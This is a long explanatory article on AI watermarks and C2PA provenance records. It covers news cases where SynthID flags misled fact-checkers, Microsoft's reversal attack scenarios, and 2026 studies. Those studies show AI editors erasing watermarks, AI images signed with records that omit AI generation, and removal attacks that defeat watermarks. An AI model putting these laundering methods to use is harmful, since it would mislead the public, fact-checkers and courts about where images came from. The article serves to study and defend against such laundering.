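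For the PolitiFact fact-check *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, Briceño (2026) uploaded the picture to Google's chatbot Gemini, which reported a SynthID watermark. The watermark correctly showed that a Google tool had created or edited the picture, which was a good reason to distrust its details. It could not show that the picture was based on a real video frame, which fact-checkers established by finding the video. Briceño's article calls the picture both "manipulated" and "AI-generated", and a reader who had not seen the video might take "AI-generated" to mean that an AI model had invented the scene.

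In *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*, Roley found some users condemning the agents with the picture and others claiming it proved that Pretti was drawing a weapon. On 29 January Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Durbin's office said that staff had found the picture online and had not realised it was edited, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

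Newsrooms made the same kind of mistake. The cable channel MS NOW aired a portrait of Pretti with broader shoulders, a deeper tan and a less prominent nose than in the original. It had taken the picture from the internet without noticing the changes, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). Durbin and the channel wanted people to take Pretti's death seriously, and neither appeared to want to discredit the record of the shooting, but their mistakes made them easy to criticize.

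### A pilot in Kuwait and a fire in Erbil

On 2 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Kuwait's air defences mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. A picture soon appeared of a local man confronting a kneeling American pilot, and some media outlets published it. The pilot in the picture has four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in it.

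A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier version of the picture on Telegram that matched the sharp one exactly, except that it was blurry and had none of the detail in the pilot's face. AI detection tools classified this version as real. AFP concluded in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) that the encounter appeared genuine and that the sharp picture may have been made from the blurry one.

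Many people did not check beyond the watermark. MEAWW's *Did a Kuwaiti man confront a US fighter pilot* cited SynthID and the missing fingers, and told readers that the image was a fake created by AI. It also quoted Grok, the chatbot on X, which gave a similar verdict but added that real videos showed local people helping pilots.

The main danger in Minneapolis was that people would believe an invented detail, and the watermark helped to correct them. In Kuwait, people mistakenly took the watermark as evidence that the whole encounter hadn't happened.

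AFP describes a third picture, which shows a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq after Iranian strikes on 1 March. It also carried SynthID and had a real original, which showed a far smaller fire and less smoke. Readers who accept the picture will badly overestimate the damage, and those who reject it because of the watermark will wrongly doubt that there was a fire.

### What fact-checkers call an enhanced picture

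Fact-checkers disagree on how to classify such pictures. Snopes rated the picture of the pilot fake. In *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, Christensen acknowledged that somebody might have enhanced an existing image, but explained that Snopes considers such pictures fake even when they start from authentic ones. Full Fact, in *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), instead described the picture as an AI-enhanced still from the real video.

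Snopes has a reasonable argument, since nobody should use an invented face or hand as evidence. But a headline about a "fake image" of a man confronting a pilot will leave some readers believing the confrontation never happened. Full Fact's wording avoids this with one more clause.

The word "enhanced" can mislead too. Four days after the Minneapolis shooting, a Facebook page posted an "AI enhanced" video in which Pretti's gun goes off in an agent's hand. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) argued that the right label was "AI-generated", because the tool had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks that the original footage did not show. A watermark would be the same whether the video was enhanced or generated.

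In *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, Full Fact reported that the picture had a SynthID watermark, but said this could not show whether AI had generated a new image or modified an existing one. Its checkers also compared the buildings with those at real bases and searched for earlier copies of the picture. Snopes now mentions SynthID in practically all its articles on fake images because the tool is convenient, but does not recommend it as a sole source.

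Sometimes there is no original to find. Deccan Herald's *Did Iran use AI on 'unseen' Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's photo?* included a post reporting a SynthID watermark in a picture of Iran's new leader, who had not appeared in public since taking office. An aide might have used AI to retouch a recent portrait or an old one, or to generate a new picture. The watermark would be consistent with all three, but only a retouched recent portrait would be evidence of the leader's current health.

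### Carelessness and intent

The clearest examples of people using AI edits to dismiss real events come from Iran. The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran*, a January 2026 article by Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, argued that the protests and violent crackdown were real but that accusations of AI fakery were casting doubt even on true accounts.

Alimardani described the best-known case on the radio programme On the Media, in *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. On 28 December 2025, a lone protester in Tehran sat down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. Someone zoomed in and filmed this from a tall building, and a low-quality screenshot went viral. At some point another person ran the screenshot through a generative AI editing tool, which merged two members of the security forces into one. A Persian-language Israeli government account then shared the edited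 picture. Soon people were saying the whole scene was an Israeli conspiracy.

The protester was real. Masud Piyahu, who filmed the video, announced in June 2026 that he was about to begin a ten-year prison sentence, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*. He said he had never denied filming the scene.

Alimardani mentions visible errors in the edited still but does not mention a watermark. Whoever edited it may only have wanted a clearer picture. The people who then used the errors to deny the protest had a motive to make the edit, but this doesn't show that they made it.

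Some edits exaggerate an event for political effect. The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) traced a picture from an Israeli foreign ministry account to a genuine video from the city of Hamadan. The video shows protesters standing in front of a water cannon, which the altered picture shows spraying them directly. The edit was presumably meant to win sympathy for the protesters, but it also gives their opponents something to debunk.

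In April, President Trump posted pictures of eight Iranian women with a claim that Iran was about to hang them, and urged Iran not to harm them. Alimardani (2026) explains in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* that the photographs were real, but someone had retouched them, probably with AI. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news", mainly because the claims about executions were wrong. An Iranian embassy then mocked the post with pictures of eight women generated entirely by AI. Alimardani thinks the joke worked because most people cannot, or will not, distinguish a retouched photograph of a real person from a picture of someone who doesn't exist.

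Evidence of deliberate discrediting is harder to find. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that in April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. Others circulated the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were synthetic. An investigator, Tal Hagin, found the original, but the doctored version kept circulating. The edit looks malicious because an extra leg does nothing to clarify a photograph, but nobody has identified who made it.

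Alimardani's strongest evidence of planning is a case of dubbed audio. In late December 2025, an account claiming to belong to an exiled opposition group posted protest footage and accused others of dubbing monarchist chants over it. Alimardani found that the same account had been the first to post the dubbed version. It had created both the manipulation and the accusation, and pro-government accounts quickly spread the story. Alimardani believes the government was behind it, which is plausible but is an inference.

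A denier can dismiss a real picture without editing it. After a widely shared image of bodies in a Tehran morgue proved to be AI-generated, government supporters cited it to dismiss a real photograph from the same morgue. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre* (2026) confirmed that the photograph was real by matching its walls and buildings with verified videos and a satellite image. This form of denial is effective, but it isn't input laundering, because nobody passed the real photograph through an AI tool.

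Forensic evidence can also be fake. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on a square in Tehran. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs and said they were very likely AI-generated. Experts consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one thought AI had made them. A second photographer had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari posted his original pictures beside the much more heavily processed edited versions, but expected no proof to persuade his accusers.

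If Kouchari's editing program had added an AI watermark, the accusers could have posted a genuine result from Google's detector instead of an invented heatmap. That would have been much harder to rebut, because the watermark would have been there. There is no proof in any of these cases that someone added a watermark to a real picture to discredit it, but ordinary editing already produces watermarked pictures that a denier could dismiss as fake.

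People who deny that a real photograph is genuine also have the advantage of speed. A watermark check takes a moment, while finding the original may take days. AFP's account of the Kuwait picture appeared on 10 March, eight days after the event. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim doesn't have to survive verification if it can create "an interval of doubt" first.

### The McConnell hoax

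In July 2026 SynthID helped expose a picture that really was fabricated. Mitch McConnell, the senior senator from Kentucky, had gone to hospital in June after an emergency call and had hardly appeared in public since. A picture on Reddit and X then showed McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes and in extreme distress. Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. According to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived repeated screenshots, which would have removed a signed record.

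Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reached the same conclusion. Payne cited the watermark and visual errors, and found no evidence that the picture showed a real moment.

The detector gave the same result for the McConnell picture as for the Minneapolis frame. If a nurse had leaked a blurry photograph of McConnell and someone had sharpened it with ChatGPT, the picture would have carried the same mark and probably some similar errors. Fact-checkers might also have found no original online, since the photograph would have been private. The verdict that the picture is a hoax is very likely right, but the watermark alone is not enough to establish it.

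The next dispute was over a photograph of McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao, which appeared on 12 July. People on X claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier copy, and several forensic experts saw no evidence of AI generation. The lack of a SynthID watermark could not have ruled out AI generation, because many AI tools do not add one.

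### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 different pictures of an event circulate online. Of these, 600 are untouched photographs, 150 are real photographs enhanced with AI, and 250 are fabrications. Every AI tool adds a watermark, and the detector never makes a mistake.

The detector flags 400 pictures, of which 250 are fabrications and 150 are enhanced photographs of real events. A reader who treats every flag as proof of fabrication will be wrong about 37.5% of the flagged pictures, even with a perfect detector.

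The flag is still evidence. All the fabrications carry the mark, but only 150 of the 750 real pictures do, which is 20%. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fabrication after the flag = (250 / 750) × (1 / 0.2) = 5 to 3

The odds of fabrication were 1 to 3 before the check, so the flag has multiplied them by five. In the earlier calculation, the mark gave no information about what went into a particular editor. Here it changes the odds because the comparison covers all the pictures, including those that never passed through an AI tool, and a real picture is less likely than a fabrication to have passed through one.

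That advantage shrinks as AI editing becomes routine. Suppose people use AI to enhance 450 of the real photographs instead of 150, and nothing else changes. The detector now flags 700 pictures, and 64% of them show something that happened. A flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 1.7. The detector is as accurate as before, but its flag is now much weaker evidence that a picture is fabricated.

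The result is worse when some tools add no watermark. If 150 of the 250 fabrications in the first example came from such tools, the detector would flag 250 pictures, 60% of which show something real. Of the 750 unflagged pictures, 150 would be fabrications. A reader who believed the unflagged pictures and rejected the flagged ones would be wrong about 300 pictures, half of them real photographs.

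The example also treats "shows something that happened" as a yes-or-no question. The Erbil picture would count as real, even though it showed the fire as much bigger than it was.

### When the checker changes its answer

Actual checkers also make mistakes. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security Secretary had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House picture showed a real arrest with fake tears. The White House did not dispute the alteration, and a spokesperson said "the memes will continue".

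Reporters uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to check for SynthID. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it. When they asked again a few hours later, the answer did not mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph. On the third attempt, less than an hour later, the answer was that a SynthID analysis showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* adds that Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the discrepancy.

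Schenk, in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, later found that when someone checked several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for all the others. Schenk tested a phone photograph, a phone video and an AI-generated version of each in four separate chats. The second answer matched the first every time, so real files came back as marked and AI files as unmarked. Google told Schenk on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and further tests appeared to confirm this.

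This fault does not obviously explain what happened to The Intercept. Its first upload included the earlier photograph from the Homeland Security Secretary, and Gemini correctly treated that file differently in the same answer. The second answer did not mention a watermark check. In both cases, the watermark detector may have worked properly while the chatbot misreported or ignored its result. A reader cannot easily tell, because Gemini answers in a sentence without showing the detector's score.

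Schenk quotes a Google help page stating that Gemini can recognise only content from Google's own tools, even though other companies now use SynthID. Checking a picture from OpenAI requires OpenAI's checker. A journalist who gets a negative result from one should therefore try the other.

### Microsoft's reversal scenarios

Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. They call these attacks sociotechnical because they exploit how people understand a mark, which may itself be accurate.

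In the first scenario, an attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, as a government might do with the protest picture. A checking site that reads only the watermark then reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. The attack fails if the site follows the watermark to the full record and shows the edited region with a thumbnail of the original.

In the second scenario, a forger uses a stolen camera certificate to sign a picture. A checking site can reject the picture if somebody has reported the theft and the site keeps its list of trusted signers up to date. Otherwise even a careful site will display the false camera record, much as Adobe's tool did with Horshack's picture.

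In the third scenario, someone changes the date in a real photograph's unsigned metadata, so that a current event looks old or a past disaster looks recent. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites not display unsigned metadata to the public.

Young and colleagues extend this advice to every uncertain result. They considered 60 combinations of results from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint, and found that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid signed record whose hash matches, or its watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches. A watermark on a file that has since changed does not justify high confidence. They would keep uncertain results for forensic investigators, because the public might trust them too much.

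This rule would have prevented some of the confusion over the Kuwait picture. A public checker would not have reported SynthID by itself, so nobody could have cited that result as proof of a fake. But the rule would also have hidden the watermark in the McConnell hoax, because a screenshot has a different hash from the original file. If matching records survived for only 40 of the 400 marked pictures in the invented example above, readers would get a good explanation of those 40 and no result for the other 360, including most of the fabrications.

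Less is lost if fact-checkers can still see the weaker results and publish their conclusions, as Snopes did with McConnell. Young and colleagues accept that each checking service must choose between showing less information that is very reliable and showing more that is less reliable. They also want sites to explain when a check is inconclusive.

In most of these news cases, a thumbnail of the original would help more than an outline of the edited region. An enhancement tool typically changes the whole picture, so the outline would enclose everything. A small copy of the blurry Minneapolis frame would have shown at once that the sharp details came from the tool, and a thumbnail would have worked for the Erbil fire too. But the editor must have saved the original and social media sites must keep the record, and none of these pictures reached readers with both conditions met.

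Alimardani reports that in March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended consistent labels for AI material during crises. Using the same label for enhanced and invented photographs would be consistent, but it would be as ambiguous as the watermark. Alimardani and Rigot want records that follow a picture through its edits, so that people stop assuming that any use of AI makes it fake.

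Young and colleagues left detailed studies of people's responses to these displays for later work, and urged C2PA to base its display standards on research. In the news cases, posts and replies show that some people misread a picture or its mark, but not how many. Researchers need to ask people separately whether AI changed a picture and whether the event took place, because a label could easily improve their answers to the first question and worsen their answers to the second.

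## Measured cases of laundering through editors and signing tools

Three studies from 2026 counted how often a provenance mark survives, disappears or misleads, using AI editors, a signing tool and a set of laundering steps chosen with courts in mind. The researchers could count this because they chose the inputs themselves, whereas fact-checkers usually start with a finished picture and have to work out where it came from.

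### Watermarked photographs through six AI editors

For *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang and colleagues used 100 photographs from a standard research collection: 40 with a lot of texture, 30 with large flat areas and 30 containing text. They made three copies of each photograph and marked each copy with a different watermark. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd hide bits in a picture's frequency components, while RivaGAN uses trained neural networks. They then sent each marked copy to six editors, three versions of OpenAI's GPT Image and three of Google's Nano Banana, with a written request to reconstruct the picture faithfully, producing 1,800 outputs.

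The test simulated an outsider who could use the editor normally but had no key, didn't know which watermark the picture carried and couldn't query the watermark's detector. The researchers used only pictures whose payload they could read correctly before editing, so that a failed encoding would not count as damage by the editor.

The damage was measured by bit error rate. The worst result is 0.5, not 1, because if every bit were wrong, anyone could recover the payload by flipping them all.

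Wrecking a picture also makes its payload unreadable, so the researchers needed a measure of fidelity too. One they used is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the typical difference between the two pictures' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. At a PSNR of 30, pixels typically differ by about 8, and at a PSNR of 17, by about 36.

| Editor | DwtDct error rate | DwtDctSvd error rate | RivaGAN error rate | Average PSNR |
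|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.457 | 14.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.435 | 0.496 | 0.465 | 15.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.362 | 17.0 |
| Nano Banana | 0.411 | 0.417 | 0.157 | 20.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.416 | 0.295 | 0.172 | 25.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.123 | 30.3 |

OpenAI's editors did the most damage to the watermarks, but they also changed the pictures most. GPT Image 2 kept the scenes recognisable but visibly altered exposure, texture and text-like areas. It tended to brighten dark pictures and sharpen blurry ones. Its outputs scored best on quality measures that don't compare them with the original, much as the sharpened Minneapolis frame looked better than the real one.

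Nano Banana 2 stayed much closer to its input. It still made DwtDct hard to read, but most of the RivaGAN payload survived.

These error rates are averages, and Yang and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for detection, so their study doesn't show how many pictures lost their watermark. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues counted a 32-bit watermark as detected if at least 23 bits were correct, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. With payloads of that length, an average picture from Nano Banana 2 would have 28 correct bits for RivaGAN, which would pass, 23 or 24 for DwtDctSvd, which would be borderline, and 19 for DwtDct, which would fail.

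Both companies' newer models reproduced the input more faithfully and left more of the payload readable, although the DwtDct watermark did no better with Google's newer models than with its first. If the trend continues, ordinary AI edits may damage watermarks less.

### An ordinary denoiser did as well on two watermarks

Yang and colleagues also tried conventional processing, including BM3D, a noise-reduction method from 2007. On the DwtDct watermark, BM3D produced an error rate of 0.410, about the same as Nano Banana 2, and its pictures were closer to the unmarked originals. On DwtDctSvd, it damaged the watermark more than Nano Banana 2 did, and its pictures were again closer to the originals. The weakness of these watermarks explains the results at least as well as the power of the editors does.

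The results for the RivaGAN watermark are better evidence that AI editors pose a new problem. Its error rate was 0.019 after BM3D denoising, compared with 0.123 after editing with Nano Banana 2 and 0.362 after editing with GPT Image 2.

The main new finding is that the person needs to know very little. The researchers reran the DwtDct test on Nano Banana 2, leaving out different parts of the request, including the part about hidden information, and the error rate changed by at most 0.0023. A company therefore can't solve this by blocking requests that mention watermarks. A picture desk that asks an editor to clean up a noisy photograph could destroy the photographer's watermark without knowing there was one.

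### Why redrawing a picture can lose its payload

Zhao and colleagues had studied removal by regeneration in 2024. In this kind of attack, random noise drowns the faint watermark, and a denoising program or generative model then reconstructs a clean picture. They proved a limit that applies to every possible detector, including ones nobody has invented yet:

share of marked pictures missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r)

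Here, a is the detector's false-alarm rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is an upper limit on the watermark's strength relative to the noise. If r is 1 and the detector raises false alarms on 1% of unmarked pictures, it must miss at least 91% of the marked ones.

The proof covers watermarks that change the pixels by a limited amount, but not semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring, which were harder to remove in the paper's tests. The paper's attack removed 98% of RivaGAN watermarks while keeping PSNR above 30. Nano Banana 2 returned pictures of similar fidelity but left most of the RivaGAN payload intact, so the attack designed for removal was far more effective than this general-purpose editor.

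Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can measure the noise inside their editors, so Yang and colleagues argue more abstractly. Suppose an editor condenses the marked picture into an internal description Z, then draws the output y from Z. The payload b can reach the output only through Z, and therefore

I(b; y) ≤ I(b; Z)

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. If Z describes the crowd, the building and the banners but omits a faint pattern in the pixels, the editor can redraw the protest convincingly and still have no way to restore the payload.

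A further inequality gives the minimum error rate for a given loss of information. If the output retains 0.1 bits of information about each payload bit, even the best possible decoder will get about 32% of the bits wrong. At 0.01 bits, it will get about 44% wrong.

The argument depends on Z containing almost nothing about the payload, which isn't always true. An error rate of 0.123 is possible only if the output still carries at least 0.46 bits of information per payload bit, so Nano Banana 2 must preserve a good deal of RivaGAN's signal. The researchers also tested whether changes in fine detail explained the errors, but found only a modest correlation of 0.32.

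### No verified replacement of one mark by another

The experiment measured mark removal. It did not establish provenance substitution, which also requires a verified mark from the new provider.

They sampled 100 outputs from each company and found data that looked like C2PA records in all of them, but they had no compatible program to verify the signatures and did not test for SynthID. They also did not report whether any record listed the submitted photograph as an ingredient, which would have shown readers that an earlier file existed.

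Both companies say they mark their images, so substitution probably happens. To demonstrate it, someone would have to check the same file for both marks and show that only the new one is readable.

The study leaves out watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, that are built into image generators, and it has no confidence intervals. Yang and colleagues recommend that editors preserve earlier provenance claims or link to them cryptographically.

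### AI pictures signed as ordinary edits

In *Authenticated Contradictions*, Nemecek and colleagues left the watermark intact and made the signed record misleading. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They signed one set of copies with an honest record, stating that an AI model had created the picture. Without forging a signature, they gave another set a signed record stating only that the picture had been edited in a photo editor.

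They also uploaded three versions of one of the pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker. For the version without a record, the checker reported no Content Credential. For the version with the honest record, it reported that the picture was AI-generated. For the version with the misleading record, it displayed a human edit and didn't mention AI. The pixels were the same in all three, but the checker does not check for watermarks.

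Nemecek and colleagues sort the possible results into four states, one of which they divide in two:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid record** | "Silent Zone" | "Fragile Provenance" |
| **Valid record** | "Authenticated Content" | "Verified Synthetic" if the record discloses AI generation, "Authenticated Fake" if it does not |

The name "Authenticated Content" overstates what the category shows. An AI picture from a generator that adds no watermark would also fall into it if somebody signed the picture with the misleading record.

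The researchers propose a joint check that reads both marks and compares them. The test set had seven versions of each of the 500 pictures, 3,500 in all. One version had no marks, one had only the watermark, one had the watermark and the honest record, and one had the watermark and the misleading record. For the other three, the researchers compressed the picture, cropped it or imitated a screenshot before signing it with the misleading record.

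Of the 3,500 pictures, 2,000 therefore carried contradictory marks. The joint check flagged all 2,000 and none of the other 1,500. A checking service could build something similar from existing parts, because it needs only a validator, a watermark detector and a rule for comparing their results.

### Why the joint check scored 100%

Detection was easy because the researchers knew the exact payload. The detector reported a watermark if at least 75% of the 256 bits matched. An unmarked picture matches about 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. No case was borderline, and every marked picture matched at least 90% of the bits, even after cropping or the imitation screenshot.

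A public checker would not know which watermark to expect, so it would need access to detectors from several companies. Some of those companies' watermarks may be less robust than Pixel Seal. If processing destroys the watermark, only the misleading record remains, and the joint check cannot detect a contradiction. Nemecek and colleagues consider that outcome arguably more dangerous than the one they tested.

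The researchers signed the records with their own certificate, and the public checker warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. In C2PA's terms, the records could be Valid but not Trusted. Nemecek and colleagues correctly say that a certificate from an approved product would remove the warning. But an approved product also writes much of its record automatically, and its user may not be able to leave things out. The researchers describe how Photoshop could produce a misleading record but did not test this.

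The test set contained no photographs, and no pictures with a valid record but no watermark. The lack of photographs matters because the joint check recognises disclosure by looking for C2PA's label for wholly generated media. If an AI tool erased the litter bin from the protest photograph, added a watermark and correctly applied the label for AI-enhanced media, the rule, taken literally, would classify the photograph as an "Authenticated Fake". Accepting the other AI labels would fix this, but the reported accuracy doesn't cover such cases.

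### Does C2PA allow the omission?

Nemecek and colleagues state that C2PA does not require signers to disclose that a picture came from an AI model. The current rules require this disclosure from some tools but not others.

An AI tool must give a source type whenever it creates or changes a picture, so failing to disclose its own use of AI would break the rules.

C2PA's specification doesn't require an ordinary photo editor to record a source type for an "opened" action, and C2PA's July white paper treats the source label as optional when the opened file has no manifest. If somebody opens an AI picture without a manifest and crops it, the editor can write a fully compliant record that never mentions AI. The researchers' claim holds in this case, which is the most important one for input laundering.

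Even so, a compliant record would differ from the misleading one, which, as printed, contains only an "edited" action. C2PA requires an "opened" or "created" action to come first. That rule was already in version 2.2 of the specification, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* repeats it for developers. An "opened" action would have pointed to a parent file of unknown provenance, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Unless the signing software added that entry itself, the misleading records broke the rule. The public checker warned only about the certificate.

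Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification requires every "created" action to have a source type, but it includes an example of a poster whose "created" action has none.

The specification also lets a signer declare that its list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, a reader may assume that other things happened to the file. A record that lists one edit is therefore not strictly a claim that a person made the picture, but few people who see "edited" in a checking tool will know that.

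### Laundered marks as evidence in court

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) examined whether marks on AI content could still serve as evidence after laundering. Each of 12,000 AI-generated items (4,000 images, 4,000 audio items and 4,000 videos) went through six laundering pipelines, which gave 72,000 samples. Two pipelines imitated everyday compression, cropping and social media uploads. One had a different AI model regenerate the item, two used published watermark-removal attacks, and the last combined those attacks.

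The researchers tested C2PA records and three watermarks: Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature, which is built into the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels. They also tested a system that combined all of these with zero-knowledge attestation, which proves mathematically that an approved model produced the file but doesn't reveal the model's internal values or the prompt. They set the detectors to falsely flag about one in a thousand unmarked items.

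| What happened to the file | C2PA record | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Everyday processing | 0% | 64.3% | 71.8% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Regeneration by another model | 0% | 38.9% | 52.3% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Removal attack | 0% | 12.7% | 8.9% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

Each percentage is the share of marked items that the detector still recognised. Tree-Ring did worst of the three watermarks under the removal attacks, although Zhao and colleagues had found it resilient. The table pools their attack with another, so it doesn't show which caused most of the loss.

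A court can turn such figures into a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two explanations. After regeneration, the combined system detects 78.4% of marked items and 0.1% of unmarked ones, so a positive result is 784 times as likely if the file came from a generator that marks its output than if it did not. The ratio for a negative result is about 0.22, or about 0.59 after a removal attack, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that the file did not come from such a generator.

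Neither ratio measures what a court would need to know about the protest photograph. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. If a prosecutor claims that the photograph shows a particular protest, an AI watermark may show only that somebody sharpened it.

The study goes further and judges whether the marks would be admissible, but its arithmetic does not support its verdicts. It proposes that a likelihood ratio of at least 10 should satisfy Rule 901, a number that does not come from the rule. For domestic courts it combines the evidence as

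L = 1 − (1 − 0.6p)(1 − 0.3w)(1 − 0.1z)

where p, w and z are scores from 0 to 1 for the signed record, the watermark and the attestation. It then treats L / (1 − L) as the likelihood ratio. If all three scores are perfect, L is 0.748 and the ratio is about 3, so no file could ever reach 10. Yet the study reports that the combined system meets the standard even after regeneration by another model. Once everyday processing has destroyed the signed record, p is 0 and the ratio can't exceed 0.59, which would count against the file.

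The study also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 2,400 items across the three media in its description of the test set but 2,000 for each medium in the detection table. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva do not explain how they applied watermarks designed for image generators to music from Suno or video from Sora. I would treat their detection rates as rough indications and disregard the verdicts on admissibility.

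Their practical advice holds up better. They point out that the International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied heavily on unsigned social media videos, which investigators had to corroborate in other ways. Their model jury instruction lets jurors weigh a signed record or watermark against any evidence of alteration and leaves the burden of authentication on the party offering the recording. Because everyday processing destroyed every signed record in their test, lawyers should also try to get the original file rather than a copy from social media.

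### From test results to public frequency

Only Nemecek and colleagues directly measured marks that misled about origin. In their test, separate checks would have missed the contradiction in all 2,000 misleading files. The other two studies measured how often marks disappeared, which doesn't by itself give a file a false origin. Averaging the three results would not give a meaningful rate of laundering.

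None of them measures how often laundering happens in public, because the researchers laundered every file themselves. The public rate is roughly

share of files that go through a marking tool × share of those that come out with a misleading mark

An experiment can estimate the second factor for the tools it tests. Estimating the first requires a representative sample of public files with known histories, which is hard to get because websites strip records and successful laundering may leave no sign. The news cases don't help much, because fact-checkers mostly investigate pictures that have already gone viral.

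Audits of AI tools provide a little indirect evidence. Nemecek and colleagues cite one that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the image generators it surveyed, and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. These are shares of products, though, and a few popular products may make most of the images.

The missing frequency also affects the joint check's usefulness. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 signed pictures, one is an AI fake with a misleading record. Another 50 are real photographs that people retouched with a watermarking AI tool, then saved in an ordinary editor whose record doesn't mention AI. The joint check would correctly find a contradiction in all 51, but a reader who took "Authenticated Fake" literally would be wrong about 50 of them.

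## Proposals to attest the input

A joint check can expose a contradiction only if both marks survive, and only after the misleading file exists. Other proposals would gather evidence about the input earlier, when a camera takes a picture or an editor opens one. They include cameras that prove which software they are running, mathematical proofs that an edit was only a crop, AI editors that keep the input's watermark, and checks that an editor makes before it signs.

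### Secure capture on the Pixel 10

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph from their own camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the phone creates each signing key inside a security chip, the Titan M2, which strongly resists attempts to extract the key. Before Google issues a certificate for the key, the phone must send hardware-backed evidence showing that it is genuine and started up with an approved version of Android, how recently its software received security updates, and which app asked for the key. Google then checks that the app is registered.

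These checks concern the phone and its software. They stop a home-made app from getting a certificate, but a similar check would not have stopped Horshack, whose camera was a real Nikon running Nikon's own software. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any signed claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

Each key signs exactly one photograph. If a phone reused a key, someone could link an anonymous protest picture to one that the photographer had posted under their own name. Google's certificate authority also works without user accounts and does not log internet addresses. This privacy probably makes revocation weaker. If one phone turns out to be faulty, Google presumably can't tell which other photographs came from it.

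Trusted time stamps normally require an internet connection. The Pixel 10 has a protected clock that its owner can't change, so it can sign the time offline for as long as the phone stays switched on. This would help a photographer during an internet blackout.

### What reaches the signing chip

Young and colleagues warn that secure signing must account for its inputs, but they think this is fairly manageable on phones. Android and iOS can detect when someone has taken control of the operating system, and they isolate the signing app from other apps.

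PCs are much harder to secure because the owner can usually replace or modify any program. Young and colleagues explain that a PC's security chip can prevent someone from copying a key but does little to stop the wrong program from using it. To fix this, software companies might have to move parts of their programs into the protected area, secure the connection from each sensor, limit which programs can request a signature, and bar statements that users type in. These changes would mean rebuilding most applications.

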